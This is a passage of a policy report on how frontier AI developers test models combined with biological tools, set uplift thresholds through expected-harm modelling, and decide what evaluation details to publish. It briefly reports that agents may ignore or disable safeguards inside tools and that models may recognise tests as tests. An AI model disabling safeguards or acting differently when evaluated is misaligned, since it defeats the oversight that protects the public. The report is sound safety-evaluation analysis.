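
The case for making frontier developers responsible is that they can see what their agents do. They can log each tool use, require human approval for risky work, or limit such work to trusted users. The Frontier Model Forum points out that monitoring designed for chatbots is not enough, because warning signs may be spread across code, data requests and several tools, with no single message that looks dangerous. Some companies already limit how quickly the public gets access to agents that use biological tools, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026).

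Google DeepMind is unusually well placed to test general-purpose models combined with biological tools, since it develops both Gemini and AlphaFold. According to the Forum, the company and its sister firm Isomorphic Labs have made evaluation methods for agents a near-term biosecurity priority.

Frontier AI developers have no control over most biological tools. University groups and small companies around the world make them, often with little computing power, and anyone can download the open ones. If someone ran such a tool with an open-weight model on their own computer, no frontier developer would see it. The Forum, an industry body, says its members cannot monitor all these tools, which is true, though saying so also serves its members' interests.

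Tool makers could do more. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) cites a finding from the International AI Safety Report that only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. *Reducing AIxBio Risks*, by the non-profit NTI, proposes "managed access", under which makers would assess a tool's risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. But agents may ignore or disable barriers inside a tool, according to the Forum, which cites RAND experiments from July 2026 as evidence.

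RAND has also called for controls beyond the frontier companies. RAND's nine proposed measures include protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

Neither frontier developers nor tool makers can manage the risk alone, but frontier developers should be responsible for testing models in combination with biological tools. They have versions of their models without safeguards and can test them with open tools without asking anyone's permission. Tool makers are better placed to decide whether to release a dangerous tool openly.

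### What a combined test would have to measure

A combined test should compare the agent with the tool, the agent without it, and the tool run by a standard script or a competent person. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell whether a good result came entirely from the agent or entirely from the tool. They should also give each setup the same time and number of attempts, and repeat the test enough times to avoid the problem that Wang and colleagues had.

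A test of AI agents that use biological tools would have to cover a whole project, including finding and installing the tools, because scores on separate steps can overstate or understate an agent's ability to complete it. An agent that completes each of eight steps 90% of the time would finish all eight only 43% of the time if it never noticed its mistakes. An agent that checked its work and redid failed steps could do much better.

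The tests should also include people, because the Forum's first two kinds of actor are human. Novices and experts could attempt the same harmless project, with some members of each group using an agent and the tools and others using only the tools. The novices' results would show whether agents reduce the expertise needed, and the experts' results would give some indication of whether agents let them do more than they could with the tools alone. Another group of agents working alone would show how much depends on human help.

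Evaluators would also have to find out whether the designs work. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that designing a new virus with a tool and then testing it would probably be too dangerous and costly, and recommends that governments regularly review the published evidence instead. Lee and colleagues suggest laboratory tests on safe substitutes, such as harmless proteins. These tests can show whether an agent's designs work, though success wouldn't prove that the agent could produce something dangerous.

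Developers should separately test whether their monitoring would detect a harmful project spread over many ordinary-looking actions. The agents might recognise any of these as a test, which Lee and colleagues say is more likely in agentic work than in conversation.

Finally, evaluators would have to publish how they set up the agent, including its time limit, its software and how much help it received. Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* that interpreting such results depends on design choices that evaluators often don't document. In an early example, OpenAI reported that a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o succeeded at an AlphaFold task 10% of the time and that o1 never did. RAND says developers' reports of such tests have often lacked detailed methods, so a low score could reflect a weak model or a poor setup.

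## Whether one measurable threshold could apply to every company

Two companies could get identical results on a well-documented test and reach opposite conclusions, because each sets its own threshold in vague terms. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum based on expected harm. They worked out a usable limit for cyberattacks, but for biology they could only describe what a limit would look like, because nobody has the necessary measurements.

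### What "significant" leaves open

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that leaving "significant" uplift undefined may make it hard to compare companies reliably. It wrote in May 2025 that agreeing on a definition could be useful, but it didn't suggest one.

Defining a significant gain would first require choosing whether to measure the relative increase in success or the number of additional people who succeed. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 1% to 3% on one task and from 40% to 60% on another. The first gain triples the success rate but helps only two more people in every hundred, while the second multiplies it by 1.5 and helps twenty more. A company could defend calling either gain significant and the other not. Statistical significance doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on the size of the study. With enough participants, even a trivial gain would be statistically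 significant, whereas the Active Site trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate one.

The baseline matters just as much, and companies have compared their models with the tools of 2021, the online resources of 2023 or whatever the public can get now. Suppose that 24% of novices complete a task with a new model, and that a company counts any doubling of the success rate as significant. All the numbers in this table are invented.

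| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Gain from the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 4.8-fold | Over the threshold |
| Resources of 2023 | 10% | 2.4-fold | Over the threshold |
| Everything available now, including older AI models | 20% | 1.2-fold | Under the threshold |

The model is the same in every row. If the baseline moved at each release, five successive 1.2-fold gains would raise the success rate about 2.5-fold without any model crossing the threshold.

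Companies should report results against both a fixed and a current baseline, because the two inform different decisions. Governments planning defences need to know how much AI has added to the danger altogether, which a fixed baseline shows. A current baseline shows how much a particular release would add, which matters for deciding whether withholding it would achieve anything.

However, fixed baselines are becoming harder to measure, because researchers can't give participants the internet of 2021 and most volunteers have now used a chatbot. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect that finding out what people can do without AI will become increasingly difficult, and think that trials with recruited participants may eventually be the only way. Biology poses further difficulties. Participants in an expert discussion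 that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised in January pointed to uncertain data, results that vary between settings, and the role of tacit knowledge. One partial remedy is to keep using the results of people who have already done a task without AI, such as the internet-only group in the Active Site trial.

### How the proposal measures harm

Anterola and colleagues want all companies to share a minimum threshold and a common procedure for measuring models against it, though any company could still set a stricter limit. They worry that when outsiders can't compare thresholds, a company with weak ones can claim to be as careful as its rivals, who then come under pressure to relax their own.

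They take their method from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose tests that indicate what a model can do, estimate how a model with given scores would change each part, and combine the results. The basic formula is:

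expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt

The harm due to AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all scenarios. For biology, Anterola and colleagues measure harm in casualties.

An attempt succeeds only if the attacker gets through every stage, so the probability of success is a product:

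probability of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

Each p is the chance that an attacker who has completed the earlier stages also completes this one. Ignoring this condition can lead to large errors. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance at each of two stages and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives a 25% chance of completing both. The true figure is 41%, because most attackers who pass the first stage are from the group with a 90% chance of passing the second.

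At some stages an attacker has a choice of routes. If r₁ and r₂ are the chances that two independent routes will work, and the attacker can try both, the chance of getting through the stage is:

1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂)

### A worked example

In an imaginary process with four stages, people make ten attempts a year, and each success causes 1,000 casualties. Without AI, an attacker has an 80% chance of getting through the first stage. The second stage has two routes, with chances of 20% and 10%, so the chance of getting through it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. The chances at the third and fourth stages are 5% and 25%.

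Multiplying the probabilities of the four stages gives a 0.28% chance of success, so expected harm is 10 × 0.0028 × 1,000, or 28 casualties a year. Analysts who overlooked the weaker route at the second stage would have calculated only 20. The next table shows what happens when AI changes one or more parts of the process.

| Change | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected casualties a year |
|---|---|---|
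| No AI | 0.28% | 28 |
| First stage rises from 80% to 100% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Third stage rises from 5% to 10% | 0.56% | 56 |
| Every stage becomes 1.2 times as likely | 0.58% | 58 |
| Attempts double, with no change in skill | 0.28% | 56 |

A model that raised the chance of success at each of the four stages by a factor of 1.2 would do slightly more harm than one that doubled the chance at the hardest stage. A company that tested each stage separately might see four small gains and miss their combined effect. It could also miss the effect in the last row, because no biology test measures how many people decide to try.

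Analysts can adjust the result for how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm with AI by a number that is 1 for ordinary public access, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. A limit on expected harm would therefore apply to a model together with its safeguards, and a company with strong safeguards could release a more capable model than a company without them. But the company would have to show how many dangerous users its safeguards exclude. The values in the paper's cyber estimates are the researchers' assumptions.

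### Do early stages matter less?

Anterola and colleagues argue that even very large gains at the early stages, which depend on information, may not raise the chance of success much while the practical stages remain hard. But when the chances at each stage are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the total. The argument therefore has to rest on the early stages having little room left to improve and on the total remaining low.

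In the example, the first stage can improve by a factor of 1.25 at most, because no probability exceeds 100%, whereas the third could improve by a factor of 20. This is a good reason to expect the next model to add little at the first stage, but earlier models may already have added a lot there. If the chance at the first stage had been 10% before AI and had since risen to 80%, AI would already have made success eight times as likely, and that whole increase would count as uplift against a 2021 baseline.

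The evidence that early stages have little room left for improvement is also indirect. Anterola and colleagues point out that models score near the maximum on written questions about the earliest stage. However, people who use those models might still fail at that stage fairly often.

Raising the chance of success at the first stage to 100% adds only 0.07 percentage points to the total chance of success. That means seven more casualties a year if each success causes 1,000 casualties, but 7,000 more if each causes a million. A low probability is reassuring only if the harm is limited, and developers worry about biology largely because the harm might not be limited.

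### Why biology has no usable limit yet

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues found a test that could serve as a trigger, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that no model had completed before 2026. They report that GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. They propose that any company whose model reliably completes the whole attack at least some of the time, with a fixed computing budget, should have to strengthen its safeguards.

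They looked for an equivalent test in biology using three criteria from Murray and colleagues: models must not have saturated it, the research community must accept it, and it must be clearly relevant to the risk. They also wanted the test to represent the whole process. The table summarises their July 2026 assessment.

| Candidate | Room for higher scores | Acceptance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
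| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Several companies | One stage |
| Long-form questions about biological threats | No | Accepted | One stage |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | Little | Accepted | Up to three stages |
| TroubleshootingBench, on practical laboratory problems | Yes | OpenAI only | Two stages |
| Anthropic's test of modelling biological sequences | Yes | Anthropic only | One stage |
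| OpenAI's tests of agents with biological tools | Unknown | OpenAI only | One stage |
| Anthropic's uplift trials | Not applicable | Anthropic only | Nearly the whole process |

No candidate meets all the requirements. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process, but outsiders can't repeat them. The Virology Capabilities Test is widely accepted, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of about 61% still leaves room for improvement, but the test covers only one stage of the process.

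Requiring a single test to cover everything may be too demanding. A set of tests, one accepted for each stage, could supply the same information if analysts combined the results properly. Judging by the paper's survey, this is also some way off, since only Anthropic's trials cover the later practical stages well.

Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the limit they would set if they had the data, which they call a "target specification". Experts would estimate how much a model improves each stage and how uncertain they are. A computer would then draw thousands of combinations from those estimates and calculate the overall uplift for each. Companies would have to act if the 90th-percentile uplift exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as the twofold mark Anthropic has used in its own trials.

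Read literally, this rule is cautious, because it would take effect when only one in ten of the simulated results exceeded a doubling. Two panels with the same best guess could reach different verdicts if one was less certain, since wider uncertainty raises the 90th percentile. That may be appropriate for a catastrophic risk, but it gives a company an incentive to choose confident experts.

The specification also requires the uplift to be concentrated at the hardest stages. Anterola and colleagues include this condition so that gains at saturated stages don't trigger the limit, because they say such gains leave the overall chance of success unchanged. This is true only of future gains. Their method requires a baseline of the world before AI, and measured against that, past gains at those stages count in full toward the change in the overall chance. The rule would be more consistent if it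 dropped this condition and was based only on total uplift.

### The case against a common number

There is almost no history against which to check a number for biological risk. Analysts of cybercrime can compare their estimates with recorded breaches and losses. In biology, according to Anterola and colleagues, successful sophisticated attacks have been effectively absent in modern times, so nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Jackson and colleagues write that analysts can't validate their estimates without the outcomes those estimates are meant to prevent.

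Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. But that limit is loose. Twenty years without a certain kind of attack would rule out only an annual probability above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Estimates for the most serious attacks are far lower, so the historical record can't be used to check which of them are accurate.

Analysts must rely on expert judgement instead, and experts have misjudged how quickly models would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected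 AI to do so after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

The survey also shows how hard it is to translate a test score into a risk. The median expert estimated a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a very demanding laboratory task, slightly less than for the written test. Laboratory success should be more alarming, because it is much closer to an actual weapon. The difference is small and may be noise, but a threshold based on these estimates would treat a good score on a written test as at least as dangerous as widespread laboratory success.

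*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) contains the most thorough attempt at a full calculation, which covers epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. Righetti assumes that AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to complete the demanding laboratory task and helps attackers to plan. Expected deaths then rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the second figure.

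Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the calculation and gave their own estimates, with medians of 2,000 deaths a year without such AI and 8,000 with it. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths in the original estimate at about $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI classes harm as severe in its framework. At the same value per death, the reviewers' 6,000 additional deaths come to about $50 billion. Although the two sets of estimates are fairly close, the same hypothetical model would reach a fixed $100 billion limit on Righetti's figures but fall well short of it on the reviewers' medians.

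Breaking a process into stages can make a guess look like a measurement. Suppose each estimate for the last three stages in the worked example could be half or double the true value. If all three erred in the same direction, the true chance of success could be anywhere from 0.035% to 2.24%, a 64-fold range. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that adding detail was worthwhile with so little data and warned that it could create a "false sense of accuracy". Analysts also usually treat stages as independent, although a model that is good at one is probably good at others, and a calculation with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related.

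Even good data doesn't remove the problem. Anterola and colleagues put the chance of completing one kind of cyberattack at 60% using the simulated network and at 8.4% by multiplying estimates for each stage. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but don't resolve it.

### Why unstated judgements are worse

A company that calls a model's uplift insignificant has already guessed how likely people are to succeed with the model's help. Leaving that guess out of the framework doesn't make it more accurate, and outsiders can't tell whether the company assumed few attackers, a hard final stage or limited harm. If the framework included numbers, outsiders could at least find the assumption they disagree with and see how much the result depends on it.

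Murray and colleagues also argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If analysts predict that AI will increase damage tenfold and annual losses don't change, they have to review their assumptions, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome. The argument is strong for cybercrime, but in biology the number of attacks would probably stay at zero for years whether the prediction was right or wrong.

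Single stages are easier to check. Murray and colleagues suggest predicting the results of uplift studies beforehand, and forecasters did this for the Active Site trial. Their forecasts were much too high, but because they gave numbers, everyone could see the size of the error.

Rough numbers can also support decisions that don't need a precise limit. Jackson and colleagues recommend using several risk calculations with different assumptions. Two calculations may produce different estimates of the number of deaths but both show that one safeguard would prevent more deaths than another, which is enough to decide which safeguard to fund first.

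A binding limit on expected casualties would be a mistake for now, because whether a model exceeded it would depend mostly on who made the estimates. But companies could already define "significant" in measurable terms. For example, they could agree that uplift is significant if the share of novices who complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks is at least 15 percentage points higher with a model than it was among people who had only the internet in 2025. Outsiders could then tell whether a model had met the definition, and companies couldn't avoid it by changing the baseline, although the result wouldn't show how likely an attack is.

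### What expert elicitation would have to supply

A limit based on expected harm would need a much larger exercise, in which experts make estimates through a structured procedure called elicitation. In the version Murray and colleagues use, each expert first makes an estimate alone. The group then discusses the estimates, the experts revise their own, and the organisers combine them. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range.

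To connect the estimates to test results, the organisers choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark. They ask experts to estimate the chance of success at a stage if a given task were the hardest a model could reliably do. A single scenario can take the experts up to a month of part-time work.

SaferAI has tried the method on cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) developed nine scenarios with four specialists, and nine experts took part in the elicitation. According to Anterola and colleagues, those nine experts estimated uplift for only one of the scenarios. Language models simulating experts produced the other estimates, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. Using AI this way is inexpensive, but Jackson and colleagues warn that having such systems estimate their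 own danger is circular.

For biology, the experts would have to estimate:

- the chance of getting through each stage without AI, for each type of attacker and against an agreed baseline
- the same chance with models at several levels of ability, again for someone who has completed the earlier stages
- which stages have alternative routes, and whether an attacker could realistically try more than one
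- how many people would make an attempt each year, and how much harm a success would do

Anterola and colleagues give no values for the last item, so they could not have calculated expected casualties even with perfect estimates for every stage. They want panels to include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence, as well as people who understand what benchmark scores mean. Few people know both biology and AI well, and those who do often work for or with the companies whose models they would be judging.

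Existing studies each supply part of what is missing. RAND's exercise had an internet-only comparison group but scored whole plans, not separate stages. SaferAI has estimated risk by stage, but only for cyber risks. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on biological and similar risks in connection with the EU's AI Act, and SaferAI is responsible for its risk calculations. The consortium could start with the stages that researchers can reproduce safely using harmless materials, because those are the only stages whose estimates a laboratory trial could later prove wrong.

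## How much of an evaluation should be published

Nobody can check a company's conclusion about a model without knowing how the company tested it, but some of the details useful for checking could also help someone misuse the model. The Frontier Model Forum and a group of outside researchers have each proposed what a company should publish. Their proposals overlap more than they differ, and in spring 2025 leading companies left out details that should be public under both proposals.

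### What openness gains and risks

Openness lets other researchers find mistakes. For example, researchers from SecureBio and RAND could correct the original account of the DNA task in the Active Site trial only because they had the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

Publishing an evaluation can create an information hazard, for example by revealing a prompt that gets past a model's refusals. It can also create what the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls an attention hazard, in which a report contains nothing secret but still alerts people to a kind of misuse they had not considered.

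Apart from concerns about weapons, evaluators have reason to keep tests secret because later models may train on published questions and score well from memory. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends withholding a large part of a test set for this reason. This is a good argument against publishing a whole benchmark, but a weak one for withholding a single sample question.

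### The Forum's three tiers

In its March 2025 brief, the Forum sorts information into tiers by who should see it. An asterisk marks items that can move to another tier depending on the result.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; area of biology; general method; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' expertise; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
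| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; techniques for improving the model's performance\* |
| Private | The developer and others responsible for guarding against the risk, such as government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model\*; training data; private datasets |

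A threat model describes who might attack, how, and what help they would need. A complete one would in effect outline an attack, so the Forum would show it only to trusted contacts, and would keep it mostly private if the threat were severe enough.

The Forum would share information more widely only when there is "high confidence" that doing so creates no hazard. ISED distinguishes almost the same three audiences, but its default is for evaluators to be as open as possible and decide deliberately what to withhold. The two defaults lead to different decisions when the hazard is uncertain, which is common because nobody can say for certain what an attacker would find useful.

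The Forum recommends that the detailed methods of uplift studies stay within trusted networks or remain private. But it later helped to fund the Active Site trial, whose researchers published their tasks, success rates and statistical methods. They could do so safely because the trial's virus was harmless, which suggests that the recommendation should depend on a study's materials rather than its type.

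### When the result changes the tier

Naming the model is harmless if it did badly, but if evaluators found a way to get dangerous help from it, attackers would learn from its name which model to use. The Forum would therefore keep a specific weakness private until the developer had fixed it or a set period, such as 12 months, had passed. The brief gives conflicting advice about models that the public can already use. It recommends in one passage naming the model so that outside security experts can help, and in another withholding the name if the weakness could significantly increase the risk.

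Some experts the Forum cites argue that a company should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when it finds that the model has one. If the model can't help an attacker, describing how it failed reveals little that an attacker could use. Outsiders also need the details to judge whether the claim is true. A company that finds a dangerous ability might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

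The companies' incentives strengthen this argument. A company that claims its model lacks a dangerous capability can release it with weaker safeguards, so the public is less protected if the claim is wrong. But a High rating, such as the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.6, brings extra safeguards, so readers have less reason to demand proof of it.

However, the argument applies better to a model's answers than to the questions, because a question about building a weapon is just as sensitive when the model gets it wrong. Companies also often report together that a model has one dangerous capability and lacks another. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached its lower threshold, for known weapons, but not its upper one, for novel weapons. It called the second decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. That claim of inability needed more outside checking than the earlier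 ones, but test questions about novel weapons are also the most sensitive.

A company can publish its reasoning and how much effort it put into an evaluation without publishing the questions. Anthropic published some of these details for Mythos 5.1. It reported that in a task on designing RNA sequences, it gave the model a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the small units of text that models process). It told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours.

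These figures were enough for outsiders to raise an objection. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, from September 2026, estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have scored higher with a larger budget. The reviewers still agreed that the model had probably not crossed the upper threshold. It is hard to see how an attacker could use any of these numbers.

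Other claims of inability are much harder to check. In its model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google DeepMind relies on tests of the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had not reached any of the company's thresholds, and on an assessment that the new model has no meaningful new capabilities. The claim is only as good as the evidence that the two models are alike. The company explains on its *Frontier safety* page that its model cards summarise results and separate safety reports give them in full.

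### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its eight authors include researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They wanted to prevent a repeat of cases like that of the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker, Merck, obscured worrying data for five years.

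STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Relevance to a threat:** which attacker and ability the test concerns, what score would show that the model has or lacks that ability, and a sample question with an answer
- **Construction and grading:** how many questions there are, who wrote the answer key, and how consistent the graders were
- **Drawing out the model's abilities:** which version the company tested, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools and computing power it used
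- **The model's performance:** average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- **Comparison:** how well people did, who they were and how long they had, or why there is no human comparison
- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether they disagreed

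Each criterion has a minimum and a fuller requirement. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum, one point for also including all or most of the rest, and no points otherwise. For example, the criterion on conditions for human participants requires a report to state at least their time limit and resources. The fuller requirement is to also describe what motivated them and how long they actually took.

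Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so between 19 and 23 apply to any one test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies. The information must also be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. This rule is strict, but it saves readers from searching several documents.

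STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test. It also leaves out red-team exercises and, apart from some preliminary advice, uplift studies. That is a large gap, because Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up only about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations and 50% of OpenAI's, compared with 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found the other kinds of test harder to interpret because companies reported too little about them.

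### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to three companies' reports.

| Model | Report released | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 16 April 2025 | Open-ended ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 16 April 2025 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
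| Anthropic's Claude 4 | 22 May 2025 | The test it reported most fully | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 June 2025 | The test it reported most fully | 5 of 19 |

These counts overstate the companies' performance because a criterion that earns half a point counts the same as one that earns a full point. The o3 result of 11 out of 20 could represent as few as 5.5 points.

The companies omitted different things from their reports. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its scores and no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues combined the best reporting on each criterion from the three reports, the result met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. Each company could therefore have improved its report a good deal by copying the others.

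No company met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, fully explained how it drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

Some omissions made the results hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the new model was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model scored higher than experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who had answered a harder version of the test.

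The format of a test can matter just as much. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, which requires selecting every correct answer, SecureBio measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1, a real improvement that the easier version did not show. OpenAI could not have pointed this out in its o3 report, because SecureBio published its recommended method later.

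Reed and colleagues had all helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people might score some criteria differently. For most tests, two of them scored separately before the group settled any disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. They chose companies that already published a lot and left out some that had published too little for a useful comparison, so the industry as a whole was probably less open than these scores suggest.

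All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores reflect what companies did in spring 2025 without its guidance. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for later models. Reporting may have improved since then. The computing limits that Anthropic gave for Mythos 5.1, for example, are the kind of detail STREAM asks for, but one example is weak evidence of how 2026 system cards would score overall.

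### Where the two schemes differ

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks only | Public statement of the attacker, the kind of threat and the AI abilities of concern |
| Sample question | Public, without hazardous details | The same, plus a sample answer and whether the question is typical |
| Human baseline | Public score and participants' expertise | The same, plus recruitment, time limits, resources and incentives |
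| Effort to draw out the model's abilities | Public summary, such as hours spent; details for trusted networks | Public account of prompts, tools, computing limits and fine-tuning; sensitive parts go to a third party |
| Statistical detail | Public explanation of the analysis and its limitations | The same, plus uncertainty, number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Reasons for the decision | Public risk level; detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Public account of what each test contributed and what would have changed the conclusion |

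STREAM and the Forum's brief agree on sample questions and human baselines, and STREAM mostly asks for more detail. The Forum published its brief four weeks before the o3 report and described it as reflecting its members' preliminary thinking. The Forum already considered a sample question safe to publish, but none of the three companies, all Forum members, included one that spring.

The disagreement over threat models is smaller than it looks, because the Forum objects to publishing "fully specified" ones and STREAM asks only for an outline. Companies already publish outlines. Anthropic included a section on its threat model for known weapons in a public risk report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* says the company used public literature, case studies and experts' views to look for scenarios in which the model could contribute to severe harm.

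The main disagreement is over whether to publish how evaluators draw out a model's abilities and how they interpret the results. The Forum says many experts wanted the methods for drawing out abilities to be made public, but there was not enough agreement to recommend it.

### Hazard or commercial secrecy

The risk of helping an attacker justifies leaving out a detail only if that detail would help more than what is already public does. It doesn't justify leaving out human baselines, which the Forum itself says are unlikely to increase the risk. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain their absence from the Gemini report either, since other researchers had already published the scores. Google DeepMind may not have thought the comparison necessary, or may have found it unwelcome.

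Confidence intervals are equally harmless to publish. ISED gives the example of a model that scores 83% on 100 questions, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. Without the interval, a reader might wrongly conclude that a model scoring 87% was better. However, STREAM also asks for results under different conditions, which a company would have good reason to withhold because they could show an attacker which tools or prompts produce the most dangerous answers.

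Hazard better explains why sample questions are missing, particularly from tests about weapons. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether these tested recall or planning. A redacted example, like the one OpenAI had published in its early warning study, would have helped. But STREAM's own invented example blacks out the pathogen, the genetic change and every step of the answer, so a reader learns little beyond the format and difficulty. The consultancy Deloitte supplied Anthropic's questions, so there may also have been a commercial reason to keep them private.

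Some details of how evaluators draw out a model's abilities are riskier to publish than others. Methods for getting past safeguards are plainly hazardous. Fine-tuning data and the software around a model could help both attackers and competitors, so an outsider can't tell which concern led a company to withhold them. Disclosing limits on time or computing power would not help either group very much. SecureBio has publicly stated which pre-release version of a model it tested and how much reasoning effort it allowed, so at least these details are safe to publish in practice.

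EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* collects results from AI benchmarks in general and finds that 78% of those results leave out at least one detail of the setup. The most common omissions are the limit on answer length (77%) and the settings that control how the model chooses its words (76%). Evaluators leave these details out even when the subject is harmless, so hazard is probably not the main reason they are missing from biology evaluations. Either secrecy or carelessness could explain the omissions.

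The argument that publication could help attackers is weakest for the results that would have changed a company's conclusion. "We would have raised the risk level if the model had beaten experts on three of these five tests" contains no biology that an attacker could use, but publishing it would make it harder for the company to explain away a bad result. A more defensible reason for leaving such statements out is that companies weigh all their evidence together and may not know in advance which combination would persuade them. Reed and colleagues suggest that a company could publish an indicative set of results beforehand and still depart from it if it explained why. OpenAI already uses "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic has published thresholds for single tests without saying how it would combine them.

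The Forum gives both misuse and "proprietary concerns" as reasons to keep training data private, which makes these motives harder to separate. Both can be legitimate, but only the risk of misuse gives the public a reason to want the data kept private. Companies should therefore state whether they left something out because it is hazardous, because publishing it would contaminate the test, or because it has commercial value.

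### Having someone else check what is missing

STREAM doesn't penalise a company for withholding sensitive details if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party vouches for them in the report. This would work well with the Forum's middle tier, whose trusted networks already include suitable checkers. It would also address most of the commercial objection, because a checker can review the details without passing them to competitors.

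The value of this arrangement depends on what the checker examines. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and says that the company relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. The review concerned automated AI research, but the same could happen in biology. A checker should say both whether the unpublished evidence supports the company's conclusion and whether publishing it would be dangerous. Embedded assessors could do this for biology if their terms, which let companies require some redactions, still let them publish both answers.

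Anthropic disclosed no outside check, before release, of its chemical and biological conclusions about Mythos 5.1, although it had given outsiders a similar version to examine for other risks. The September reviewers noted that the decision depended heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. To check those experts' opinions, someone outside the company would have needed to see their full assessments and put further questions to Anthropic, and publishing more about the automated tests would not have been a substitute.

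## Whether companies keep to their frameworks, and how the frameworks are graded

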